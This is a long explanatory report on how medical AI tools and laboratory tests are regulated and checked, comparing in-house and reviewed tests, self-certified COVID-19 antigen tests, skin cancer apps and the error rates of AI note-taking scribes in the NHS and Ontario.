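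The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. A new AI model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation by performing well with real patients. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's working life, a way for the public to search for safety information and adverse incidents, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that these powers would include fines for manufacturers that break the law.

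Staged authorisation addresses a weakness in New York's system, because the checker would see how a tool performs in use as well as the evidence its maker gathered beforehand. It also allows for how little small tests can prove. After 300 supervised discharges without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate would be about 1 percent, and the regulator might allow an agent to work on one ward with a pharmacist checking every dose. After 3,000 without a failure, that rate would fall to about 0.1 percent, and the pharmacist could check fewer doses. An agent given a new language model would have to return to an earlier stage, or at least pass new tests.

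The Commission found a problem much like the one in banking. Many makers of AI-enabled devices declare them Class I, the lowest-risk class, with no outside assessment. According to HTN, the Commission concluded that this limits understanding of the devices' risks and benefits, and that some devices may need more oversight before use. It recommended that Britain change how it classifies devices and define more clearly when software counts as one.

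Whether some in-house agents face any of these checks would depend on that definition. The MHRA says in its recent guidance on voice technology that products intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, or to draft letters for a clinician to review, are not medical devices under the current rules. An agent that only drafted discharge letters would probably also fall outside the rules, even though a wrong dose in a letter could reach the patient's family doctor.

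The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out the first steps, which include draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices and a consultation in 2027 on classifying them. A full timetable is due by spring 2027. The government has committed only to exploring staged authorisation, so no British hospital can rely on it yet. Meanwhile, the MHRA is using the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which developers test real products with regulators, to work out how to monitor AI after deployment.

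Parts of this plan would not work well for hospitals that build their own tools. The Commission favours sharing responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. When a manufacturer sells a device to a provider, the Commission wants their contract to state which risks each will control, but a hospital cannot make such a contract with itself. New models might also start out in hospitals that have shown they are ready to supervise AI, but a hospital that built the model would be supervising its own work. To keep the check independent, the MHRA could collect the monitoring data itself or require another hospital to supervise the early stages.

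In-house tools are already common in Britain. In November 2025, the MHRA's *Innovative approaches to med tech regulatory reform* reported that many NHS organisations were making good use of the health institution exemption. The MHRA has promised to put that exemption into law, and could add a requirement for outside monitoring when it does. Someone would still have to do the monitoring, and Jennifer Dixon, whose Health Foundation carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the "capacity, skills and systems" to use and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed.

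## Whether in-house laboratory tests err more than reviewed ones

The case for letting laboratories oversee their own tests is much stronger if those tests are as accurate as the ones the FDA has reviewed. Professional societies say they are, and cite proficiency tests in which laboratories nearly always get the right answer. The FDA disagrees, and used evidence of faulty tests and poor applications to justify its 2024 rule. Most direct comparisons involve tests for cancer genes, which are a small part of laboratory medicine.

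### Near-equal scores on cancer genes

Some cancer drugs work only on tumours with a particular mutation, and others fail on tumours that have one. Doctors therefore order a genetic test of the tumour before choosing a drug. The FDA approves some tests for use with a specific drug and calls them companion diagnostics, but many laboratories look for the same mutations with their own tests.

*Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays* (Kim, Bartley and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of test using proficiency testing by the College of American Pathologists (CAP). It covered 6,897 graded answers, with 2,524 for the gene BRAF, 2,216 for EGFR and 2,157 for KRAS. Both kinds of test were more than 97 percent accurate across the three genes. Accuracy differed somewhat for rare mutations, but neither kind was consistently better.

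The study included so many answers that chance is unlikely to have hidden a large difference in error rates. If half the answers came from each kind of test and the errors were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be less than one percentage point. But the answers covered only 35 samples, so the study did not test how well either kind of test detects mutations absent from those samples.

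The two groups also overlapped. More than 60 percent of the participants using an approved test said they had changed the approved procedure, for example to accept other sample types or use a different instrument, which made their tests laboratory-developed ones. The study is good evidence that laboratories can alter tests without making them unreliable, but weaker evidence about how approved tests perform when laboratories follow the procedure the FDA reviewed. A comparison of built and bought AI agents would have the same problem, because a hospital that rewrites a vendor's instructions is no longer using the product the vendor tested.

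Moncur and colleagues, in *Performance Comparison of Different Analytic Methods* (2019), compared test methods using proficiency results for the same genes. When laboratories used their own tests and named no commercial kit, they gave acceptable answers 2,913 times out of 3,001 (97.1 percent). Of 26 commercial kits, 23 were more than 95 percent accurate.

Laboratory staff know when they are analysing a proficiency sample and may take extra care with it, even though the rules forbid special treatment. The extra care probably improves results for both in-house and reviewed tests, but it could hide everyday mistakes and any difference in how often the two kinds of test lead to them.

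Proficiency testing also does not measure clinical validity. Research had already linked mutations in these three genes to how patients respond to certain drugs, but a perfect proficiency score would not have made OvaSure a useful test for ovarian cancer.

The researchers were connected to the programme they studied. In an interview, *Most Laboratory Testing For Cancer-Causing Gene Mutations Found Reliable*, they said that all of them were CAP staff or members of its molecular oncology committee and that none had a conflict of interest. CAP's standard grading left them little room to influence the scores, though they had more freedom in interpreting them.

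### What happens with patients' own samples

Real tumours can be harder to test. Moncur and colleagues found that laboratories differed widely in the smallest share of tumour cells they would accept in a sample. Mutations are easier to miss when that share is low.

In the BEACON trial of bowel cancer treatments, which ran at 221 centres in 28 countries, a central laboratory retested tumours in which local laboratories had found a BRAF mutation. According to *BRAF-V600E testing in metastatic colorectal cancer and new, chemotherapy-free therapy options*, the central laboratory clearly confirmed the mutation in 90.7 percent of cases and clearly contradicted the local result in 1.6 percent. Most of the discrepancies arose because the samples contained too few tumour cells. These figures do not separate in-house tests from approved ones and cannot show how many mutations the local laboratories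 missed.

*RAS testing in metastatic colorectal cancer*, a Dutch study, describes how a reference laboratory checked the work of 17 pathology centres. When both had looked for the same mutations, they agreed on all 163 results for the RAS genes (which include KRAS) and all 144 for BRAF. But the reference laboratory found ten mutations that the centres had not looked for. In four of these cases, the centre tested for BRAF only if a doctor asked. These patients' reports therefore left out mutations that could affect their treatment, even though the centres' tests were perfect by the usual measure of agreement.

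FDA-approved tests can leave out mutations too. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015) points out that the approved KRAS test covered only a limited set of mutations, while professional guidelines recommended testing for more. Laboratories had already added the extra mutations to their own tests. A comparison that counted only the mutations an approved test can detect would miss this advantage.

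In France, the organisers of a national exercise sent 40 laboratories 96 DNA samples from cell lines and 24 from tumour tissue. *Performance and Cost Efficiency of KRAS Mutation Testing for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* reports good agreement between the laboratories, even though some used in-house methods, and only one false positive in 1,128 results from tissue. Like the Dutch study, it shows that laboratories using a mix of methods can be very accurate, but neither study shows whether they would have done better with reviewed tests.

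### The SPOT/Dx pilot

The results of the SPOT/Dx pilot look much worse. A working group on cancer drugs and diagnostics planned the pilot to compare laboratories' own tests with an approved companion diagnostic (Zehnbauer, 2019, *Cancer Genomic Reference Samples*). The approved test was for panitumumab, a bowel cancer drug that does not help patients whose tumours have certain KRAS or NRAS mutations. Amgen, which sells the drug, and Illumina, which makes the test, volunteered the test for the comparison. Both companies could benefit if laboratories' own tests did badly.

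The pilot used two kinds of sample. To make "wet" samples, the researchers edited human cells to carry known mutations, then preserved them as a hospital would preserve a tumour. A laboratory had to process these from extracting the DNA to reporting the result. The "dry" samples were computer files of genetic sequences with mutations inserted, and they tested only the software that interprets the data. The pilot included 36 mutations, each present in 5 or 15 percent of the copies of the gene.

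*Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance* (2022) reports that 21 laboratories tested the wet samples and 19 of them also analysed the dry ones. Seven of the 19 reported every mutation correctly, three made fewer than five errors and nine made five or more. Most of the errors were missed mutations, which could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that will not work.

Counting perfect scores makes laboratories look worse than counting correct answers does. If a laboratory gives several independent answers, its chance of getting them all right falls quickly:

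| Accuracy of each answer | Chance of 10 correct answers out of 10 | Chance of 36 correct answers out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 70 percent |
| 97 percent | 74 percent | 33 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 16 percent |

About a third of laboratories with the 97 percent accuracy typical of proficiency tests would therefore get all 36 mutations right, which is close to seven out of 19.

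An Italian exercise with ten tumour specimens fits the same pattern. *The Italian external quality assessment for RAS testing in colorectal carcinoma* reports that 32 of 88 centres (36 percent) failed the first round. Nine of them failed because they missed the deadline. The other 23, or 26 percent of all the centres, had at least one false positive or false negative, which is about the share the table gives for 97 percent accuracy. Most of the centres that failed passed a second round, bringing the total that passed to 79.

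However, this arithmetic doesn't explain why nine SPOT/Dx laboratories made five or more errors. At 97 percent accuracy, fewer than one laboratory in 200 would make that many by chance. These laboratories must have had a persistent weakness, at least with samples like these. For example, a laboratory that had validated its test only for mutations in at least 10 percent of gene copies might miss many of those present in 5 percent. It would be working within its test's known limits, but a patient whose tumour had a mutation at that lower level could still get a wrong result.

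In *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis and College of American Pathologists Proficiency Testing*, Zehir, Nardi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the SPOT/Dx pilot alongside proficiency testing results and concluded that laboratories performed excellently. The College of American Pathologists, in *CAP Molecular Proficiency Testing Programs Demonstrate Accurate Clinical Cancer Sequencing Results*, argues against extending the pilot's findings to all molecular cancer testing or using them to change policy. The FDA replied that even in the reanalysis only eight of the 19 laboratories reported every mutation correctly. It described the pilot as "one of the only true head-to-head comparisons" and said the approved test had been more accurate.

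The FDA is right that the reanalysis barely changed the number of perfect scores. But the pilot does not show how accurate the approved test would be if 19 ordinary laboratories used it. Most laboratories in Kim's study that used approved tests had altered them, so some of the 19 would probably have done the same and might have made errors. The pilot is strong evidence that some laboratories' own tests miss hard-to-detect mutations, but weaker evidence that switching to approved tests would solve the problem.

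Hospitals could test AI agents with equivalents of the pilot's two kinds of sample. Giving a language model a written chart is like using a dry sample, because it tests only one component. The equivalent of a wet sample would be a fictional patient in a copy of the hospital's record system. The discharge agent would have to find the medication list, propose the right dose and enter the order in the right place. This would test the links between components, where Duke's developers found the fault in Scout's evidence check.

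### When the approved test sets the standard

In the pilot, the researchers knew the right answers because they had created the mutations themselves. Researchers often have no independent way to know the answer, so they treat the approved test as correct. Any disagreement then counts as an error by the other test, even if the approved one was wrong.

Laboratories test for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors predict whether immunotherapy will work, by staining thin slices of tumour. *“Interchangeability” of PD-L1 immunohistochemistry assays* (2019) combined studies that compared these tests and found that commercial tests often disagreed with each other. Only six of 12 comparisons between different companies' tests at the same cut-off showed enough agreement for clinical use.

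Well-designed in-house tests could perform about as well as the approved test for the same purpose, and they generally did better than approved tests that companies had developed for a different purpose. A test's design and purpose therefore mattered more than who made it. But most of these tests came from reference laboratories or laboratories led by experts, so the finding may not apply to a small hospital's first attempt.

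### Problems in laboratories' applications

Regulators see the evidence behind a test, which proficiency testing does not examine. Laboratories that used their own COVID-19 tests without FDA authorisation had to apply for it within 15 business days. Shuren and Stenzel, two FDA officials, reported in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020) that 82 of 125 laboratory applications (66 percent) had problems with the test's design or validation. The FDA rejected several applications, but in most cases it helped the laboratory correct the problem and let testing continue.

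Shuren and Stenzel saw similar problems at commercial manufacturers but gave no count, so their article doesn't show which group did worse. Conditions were also unusual, because patient samples were scarce at first and the FDA let developers use specimens to which they had added the virus or its genetic material.

New York State provides evidence from ordinary times. It told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved as submitted, because of design flaws, inadequate validation data or problems with the testing process. The figure is worrying because these laboratories knew that experts would examine their evidence, and laboratories that expect no review may prepare less carefully.

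But a deficient application does not prove that a test gives wrong results. In one case, the FDA reviewed a test for monitoring acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The maker had used only one specimen to check how well samples keep, when the FDA recommended at least ten, and it provided no data on substances that might interfere with the result. The maker withdrew the application after the FDA objected. A commenter on the 2024 rule defended the test, arguing that leading journals had published studies of it, that doctors now used it as standard care, and that the review had taken nine years and cost more than $1 million. The FDA responded that one of the three studies cited was only a feasibility study, another used a different version of the test, and the third concerned a different disease.

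On this evidence, the FDA had good reason not to clear the test. But it concluded that the test's performance was unknown, so the test could have been accurate. Similarly, the FDA estimates that 38 percent of patients receive a "problematic" laboratory-developed test, but the share who get a wrong result may be much lower.

### Twenty problem tests and a reply

In November 2015, the FDA published *The Public Health Evidence for FDA Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests*, which described 20 tests that had harmed or might have harmed patients. In *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory-Developed Tests*, Sachs (2015) noted that the report came out just before a congressional hearing, and suggested that the timing may have been a response to questions about evidence of harm at the previous hearing.

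AMP responded to every case a month later. It concluded that only a few of the tests could have caused harm that FDA oversight might have prevented. Some of its objections are convincing. OvaCheck, a test for ovarian cancer, never went on sale in the United States. Duke University's test for choosing chemotherapy was used only in research, and its underlying problem was falsified data.

Other replies are weaker. Positive results from a hospital laboratory at Dartmouth led doctors to declare a whooping cough outbreak that did not exist. AMP blamed the doctors' interpretation and noted that CAP had found the laboratory's validation sound. But the doctors were acting on false positives, and CAP's finding suggests that a test can pass professional review and still give misleading results.

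AMP also conceded that OvaSure lacked validity. It did not defend a blood test for fibromyalgia or a genetic test for heart disease risk, but argued that outside experts working under a modernised CLIA could have assessed them.

The dispute over Lyme disease tests shows how hard it is to estimate an error rate from reported cases. The FDA had described eight false positives at a laboratory that had run 50,000 to 70,000 tests. AMP divided eight by 50,000 and concluded that only 0.016 percent of results were false positives. But the eight were only the errors someone had found, since nobody had checked all the other results. AMP also wrote in its reply that both approved and in-house Lyme tests have high false-positive rates, which is inconsistent with a rate of 0.016 percent.

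The 20 cases have a similar problem. They show that harmful tests reach patients but not how common such tests are, because the FDA chose cases that had already come to light. If it had picked 300 tests at random and found serious problems with 20, it could have estimated that about 7 percent of tests were seriously flawed. Some members of Congress criticised the FDA for finding so few cases, according to Progress Educational Trust's *FDA concerned over lab test loophole*, and AMP called them a tiny fraction of the thousands of tests in use. But the FDA had not examined the other tests and found them safe. It also didn't provide a matching list of approved tests, some of which have caused harm too. AMP argued, for example, that screening men with the approved PSA blood test had led to many unnecessary prostate biopsies.

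### The CDC's test and Theranos

The two best-known failures are also poor evidence of how often in-house tests go wrong. The first was the COVID-19 test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In the developers' evaluation, *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, the test gave no false positives with other human coronaviruses or common respiratory infections. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on February 4, 2020, and the CDC began sending kits to public health laboratories. Within days, some laboratories reported that the kits were failing their checks.

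*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure of the CDC's first COVID-19 test kit to synthetic viral material that had contaminated one component and a design flaw in another that could produce a positive signal when no virus was present. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that the laboratory in charge had no written procedures for developing a test kit, and that the CDC had no agency-wide system for managing laboratory quality. NPR obtained an internal review showing that a final check had suggested the kits could fail 33 percent of the time. CDC laboratory officials released them anyway, and a working version followed in late February.

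The CDC's test falls between an in-house test and a reviewed one. A public laboratory made it, but other laboratories used it, and the FDA had authorised it on less evidence than usual. Neither the CDC's internal checks nor the FDA's emergency review stopped the faulty kits from going out. The laboratories that received the kits found the fault by testing them before using them on patients. If the CDC had made the kits only for its own use, no other laboratory could have done this.

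Theranos, a California company, sold blood tests to the public through Walgreens pharmacies from 2013. It offered most of them as laboratory-developed tests, and the FDA had cleared only one, for a herpes virus. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported doubts about the accuracy of the company's machines. Federal inspectors then found problems at its main laboratory that they considered an immediate danger to patients. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate.

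FDA review before use would probably have stopped many of these tests, because Theranos would have had to show the agency data on its machines' accuracy. But the company also misled people about its technology, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Its error rate is therefore weak evidence about laboratories run by honest professionals. The more general lesson is that CLIA's checks allowed the company to sell unreliable tests for about two years.

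### What a fair comparison would need

A fair study would begin with a random sample of tests. American researchers cannot draw one without a registry of laboratory-developed tests. Recruiting volunteers instead would probably attract the more confident laboratories. The sample would have to include unaltered approved tests, approved tests that laboratories had modified and tests that laboratories had designed themselves, with ordinary laboratories running all three.

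Each laboratory would then test the same specimens without knowing they were part of a study. Hospitals could send them in among their routine samples, with invented names and matching paperwork. The specimens should include difficult ones, such as tumours with few cancer cells, in roughly the proportions laboratories see in practice. Researchers would need to establish the right answers by a method that used neither kind of test.

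The FDA has already tried part of this. It sent makers of authorised COVID-19 tests a panel of samples with different amounts of inactivated virus, without telling them which were positive. The makers had to test the panel as a condition of authorisation. The results could be compared across tests, but the makers knew the FDA was assessing them, and the panel measured only how little virus each test could detect.

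A fair study would also need about 3,800 independent results for each kind of test to have an 80 percent chance of telling a test that is 97 percent accurate from one that is 98 percent accurate, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Such a small difference can matter a lot when a disease is rare. Shuren and Stenzel give the example of a COVID-19 test that is 98 percent sensitive and 99 percent specific. If five million people took it and 1 percent were infected, it would miss 1,000 infections and give positive results to 49,500 uninfected people, so about half of all positive results would be wrong. If its specificity fell to 98 percent, the number of false positives would double.

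Researchers could not tell from accuracy figures alone which tests are better for patients. They would also have to follow patients to see whether the results led to better treatment, and count the patients who went without a test because no approved one existed.

Researchers could use the same design to test in-house and purchased AI agents on fictional patients disguised as real ones in several hospitals' record systems. They would have to score complete tasks, and each hospital would have to record the exact model, instructions and permissions it used, since the results would apply only to that version of the agent.

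## How accurate self-certified tools prove to be

Under self-certification, a maker declares that its own product meets the rules, and no outside body checks it before use. Many commercial products reach their users this way, with no more outside checking than a hospital's own tools get. Error rates for these products cannot simply be applied to in-house tools, because commercial products have buyers who can compare them and refuse bad ones, which might make errors rarer, and makers who profit from every sale, which might make their claims bolder. These rates are still useful evidence of how far to trust a maker's own assessment, because anyone can buy a product such as a test kit and check it, while few outsiders can get access to a hospital's own AI agent.

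### The German comparison of COVID-19 tests

By late 2020, hundreds of rapid antigen tests for COVID-19, which detect proteins from the virus, were on sale in Europe. Most makers could put the CE mark on these tests themselves, and only tests for home use needed review by a notified body. In nearly all the instruction leaflets, the makers claimed a sensitivity above 90 percent. Germany's health ministry considered many of the makers' claims unjustified and asked for an independent comparison.

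The Paul Ehrlich Institute, a German government body, and its partners tried 122 of these tests on the same panel of 50 samples. They made each sample by pooling swabs from up to ten infected people (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, 2021, *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests*). They then measured the virus in each sample with PCR, which copies genetic material in cycles until there is enough to detect. A sample that needs one cycle fewer contains roughly twice as much virus. In the original panel, 18 samples needed 25 cycles or fewer, 23 needed more than 25 but fewer than 30, and nine needed at least 30.

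To pass, a test had to detect at least 75 percent of the strongest samples, or 14 of the 18. The researchers later had to replace four samples, and the target became 13 of 17. Two technicians read each result separately, and if they disagreed, the researchers counted the result as positive, which favoured the test.

Of the 122 tests, 96 passed and 26 (21 percent) failed. With so few samples, an adequate test could fail by chance, but few of the failures were close, and 24 of the 26 scored below 60 percent on the strongest samples. Four scored zero. Two of these detected nothing, and the *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2021;26(44)* (2022) explains that the other two reacted to every sample, including controls with no virus. The tests that passed detected between 28 and 86 percent of the whole panel.

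The figures in the leaflets came from patients, so they cannot be compared directly with scores on this panel. But 47 of the 122 tests did not reach 90 percent even on the samples with the most virus, which are the easiest to detect. Scheiblauer and colleagues suggest that makers picked strongly positive samples for their own studies or tested too few samples.

The failures are more troubling because the researchers took the tests from a government list of products that qualified for reimbursement. To get a test listed, its maker or distributor had to document that it detected more than 80 percent of infected patients in the first week of symptoms and correctly cleared more than 97 percent of uninfected people. The makers or distributors of the 26 failed tests had therefore provided more than a bare declaration, but their evidence had not revealed the problem. The comparison was limited to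 one batch of each product and did not measure how often each test gave false alarms.

### What a weak test means for 1,000 infected people

*Clinical Performance of Three Commercial SARS‐CoV‐2 Rapid Antigen Tests for Community-Dwelling Individuals* reports how tests from three makers performed on real patients. All three makers also had tests in the German comparison. If 1,000 infected people took each test, the number it missed would be 1,000 multiplied by one minus its sensitivity:

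| Test | Sensitivity in patients | Infected people missed per 1,000 | Result in the German comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test that just met the usual leaflet claim | 90 percent | 100 | Not applicable |
| SD Biosensor | 79 percent | 210 | Passed |
| Certest | 64.2 percent | 358 | Failed |
| Rapigen | 45.8 percent | 542 | Failed |

The weakest test would miss more than half of the infected people who took it. That estimate comes from only 96 infected patients, so the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 440 to 640. Each test was also used on a different group of people, which may explain part of the difference in their results. People with less virus are the most likely to be missed. They may be less infectious, but they could still visit a nursing home believing they were uninfected.

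The German panel ranked the three makers in the same order, but the two weak tests scored much lower on it. Rapigen's detected 17 percent of the strongest samples and Certest's detected 29 percent. The panel therefore identified weak tests well but should not be used to predict how many patients each would miss.

Germany removed the tests that failed from its reimbursement list. The EU regulation that began to apply in May 2022 puts COVID-19 tests in the highest risk class, which requires a notified body and independent laboratory testing.

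### Skin cancer apps and imaging software

A patient cannot tell from a CE mark whether anyone outside the company examined the product. Under the older EU device rules, which Britain still largely follows, makers could place much medical software in Class I and certify it themselves.

In *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (2020), Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues reviewed studies of apps that judge from a photograph whether a mole might be cancerous. According to a later review, *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, they found nine studies of six apps, covering more than 700 moles and other lesions. The apps' accuracy varied and was generally limited. The studies were also weak, because many were small or badly designed and the apps often could not evaluate the images at all.

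Two CE-marked skin cancer apps, SkinVision and TeleSkin's skinScan, had very different amounts of evidence. Freeman's team first credited skinScan with a study of 15 lesions, but according to the journal's correction to *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (2020), that study tested an unrelated app of the same name, a predecessor of SkinVision. The team found no published, peer-reviewed study of the CE-marked skinScan. SkinVision had three studies of 267 lesions in total, 66 of them cancerous or precancerous. If an app caught 80 percent of 66 such lesions, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

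*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* reports a larger test of SkinVision, on 1,204 pigmented lesions. The app's AUROC was between 62 and 72 percent. AUROC is the chance that the app will rate a randomly chosen melanoma as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Dermatologists caught 83 percent of the melanomas and correctly cleared 92.7 percent of the other lesions. The app caught melanomas about as often as they did, so its main weakness was false alarms.

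Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies of 100 CE-marked AI products from 54 vendors for reading medical images, and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of the products. A follow-up by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, covered 173 products and papers published up to March 2023. It sorted the evidence by what each study measured, from whether the software reads an image correctly to whether it improves patients' health or is worth its cost. The market grew by nearly three-quarters between the two surveys, so the 64 percent figure is not a reliable guide to today's products.

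A product without a published study may still be accurate, so that figure is not an error rate either. But a hospital that buys such a product has to rely on the maker's unpublished evidence or test the product itself. Some of the 100 products may also have had a notified body's approval, so the survey does not isolate the effect of self-certification.

### When a tool's designers also study it

Published studies may still be too favourable if the people who made the tool wrote them. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) looked for this bias in studies of tools that estimate whether someone, such as a prisoner or psychiatric patient, will become violent. They combined data from 83 studies, with 104 samples and 30,165 people. Studies reported better predictions when one of the tool's designers was an author. The effect appeared specifically in peer-reviewed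 journals, where readers might expect the most protection against it. Studies rarely disclosed the conflict of interest clearly.

This finding depends on whether a moderate risk rating counts as a prediction of violence. When the researchers grouped moderate-risk people with low-risk people instead of high-risk people, they found no clear authorship effect.

Bias is one possible explanation for designers' better results. Another is that the tool really does work better for them, because they know it well and may take more care to use it properly. This would help an in-house tool at first, when the people who built it are close to the people who use it. A hospital's developers may get genuinely good results when they test their own discharge agent, but the agent may do worse once it spreads to wards where nobody knows its weaknesses. An evaluation by staff who did not build the agent would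 be a better guide to its performance there.

### How makers vouch for AI note-taking tools in the NHS

AI note-taking tools, also known as AI scribes or ambient voice technology, record a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the notes. On January 16, 2026, NHS England announced a national registry of 19 suppliers and said the tools could save two or three minutes per consultation (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*). The list later grew to 30, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*.

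Suppliers certify themselves for this registry. NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" on their applications and endorses none of them. The hospital or other local NHS body that buys a tool is responsible for making sure it is safe.

NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) originally required suppliers to have Class I status. Manufacturers register Class I devices themselves, while devices in Class IIa or above need a certificate from an approved body, Britain's equivalent of a notified body. Class I status therefore showed that a company had accepted a manufacturer's duties, but not that an outsider had measured how often its tool's notes were wrong.

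Many of these tools no longer need even that status. Under the MHRA's guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 29, 2026), simple scribes fall outside device law, even if they suggest codes for a clinician to review. The registry now asks for device registration only where it applies, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*.

A tool's status depends heavily on what its maker says it is for. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises conversations is a medical device because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and treatment. Without that claim, it would not be one. In another, an agent saves its notes without review, decides which follow-up tests a patient needs and orders them. The MHRA considers it a device whatever its maker calls it. The agent would need an approved body's certificate if, for example, it provided decisive information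 for a diagnosis.

The Royal College of Physicians objected to the guidance in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice*, arguing that a scribe already makes judgements when it selects what is important enough to include in a summary. The college is right that a summary can influence treatment, since a doctor who reads it later may not know what was left out. But Class I status alone would not have exposed such omissions, because no outside body would have tested the tool.

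Some makers have sought an outside assessment. The vendor iatroX's *AI Scribe Regulatory Status Tracker 2026 (Living Reference)* (2026) lists TORTUS and Tandem as having obtained Class IIa certificates for their scribes in May and June 2026, Tandem's under EU law. Yet two months later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that none of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a medical device. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, which surveyed about 120 scribes, concluded that clinicians may struggle to verify which ones are registered devices.

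### How often the notes are wrong

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) explains that the patient watchdog began its research after people told local branches that scribes were introducing mistakes into their records. Stanciuc reports that the mistakes included wrong drug names and diagnoses. These accounts show that errors get past the clinicians who are supposed to check the notes, but, like the FDA's 20 problem tests, they do not show how often.

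Canada provides a more systematic test of tools that a public buyer had approved. Ontario's purchasing agency gave vendors the same two simulated consultations and had medical professionals assess the resulting notes. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports the results for the 20 vendors that won approval:

- Nine tools invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
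- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

Ontario approved these tools because accuracy counted for only about 4 percent of a vendor's score, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still qualify. Vendors had to declare that they had not edited their notes, but evaluators did not watch them produce the notes, so vendors could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. The buyer found the errors but gave them little weight, so having a buyer did little to protect patients here.

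Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these tools make mistakes. Every tool was tested on the same conversations, so a single drug name that was hard to make out could have caused most of the 12 drug errors. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also cautions that the results apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Three commercial scribes were given the same 142 consultations, including 57 recorded in Britain with real clinicians and actors as patients. The scribes produced 565 notes. An AI model searched these for possible errors, and 5,898 candidates seemed important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to reject each candidate, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 31.3 percent of the notes contained at least one. For the British consultations,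 the share was 43.4 percent.

Some of these errors could hurt a patient. One note halved the dose of paracetamol, and another replaced a skin cream called Cetraben with cetirizine, an antihistamine. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations after telephone calls, when none could have taken place. The test may have exaggerated some problems, because the scribes had no access to patient records or to names and dates that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8 percent.

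The researchers' definition of an error affected the results far more. They had one of the same models review the candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of these notes with at least one error rose from 27.8 percent to 96.5 percent.

The stricter figure is easier to defend. A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the two also accepted all 13 rejected candidates they saw. This could mean that the strict standard misses real errors, or that clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake. Fox works for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools and could benefit from evidence that scribes need more checking. The team published its prompts and findings, so others can repeat the test.

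The results of vendors' own studies also depend on the method used. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor whose automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of its notes, while clinicians reviewing the same notes unaided found errors in only 6.2 percent. Another vendor reported hallucinations in 31 percent of its AI notes and 20 percent of notes written by physicians. Without the figure for physicians, a reader might blame the AI for all the errors, even though human notes judged by the same standard also had many.

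A tool's hallucination rate looks much lower when counted by sentence instead of by note. A vendor-affiliated study, also cited by Fox and colleagues, found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and errors are independent, about 36 percent of notes would contain at least one hallucination, so a company and a critic could cite very different figures for the same performance.

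Errors in notes could matter more when an AI agent acts on them. In one consultation, a heart tracing still had to be arranged, but the note recorded it as done. A doctor might remember that the test had not happened, but an agent working from the note might not order it. Fox's study did not include agents, so it cannot show how often an error would lead to a wrong action. The researchers also had no version numbers, so they could not identify which version of each scribe they had tested.

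### Which error rates to trust

The German failure rate of 21 percent is the most reliable of these figures because every product was tested with nearly the same samples and pass mark, and the samples had a known virus content. It reliably measures the share of those 122 tests that fell below one standard in 2020 and 2021, but it does not measure how many people received a wrong result.

The best-supported finding on AI scribes is that roughly a quarter to a third of notes contained an error serious enough to count under a strict review, though this covers only three products under test conditions. Most clinicians would want to correct more notes than that, but how many more depends on the reviewer. The Ontario figures are good evidence that a public buyer approved flawed tools, but they don't reliably show how often those tools fail.

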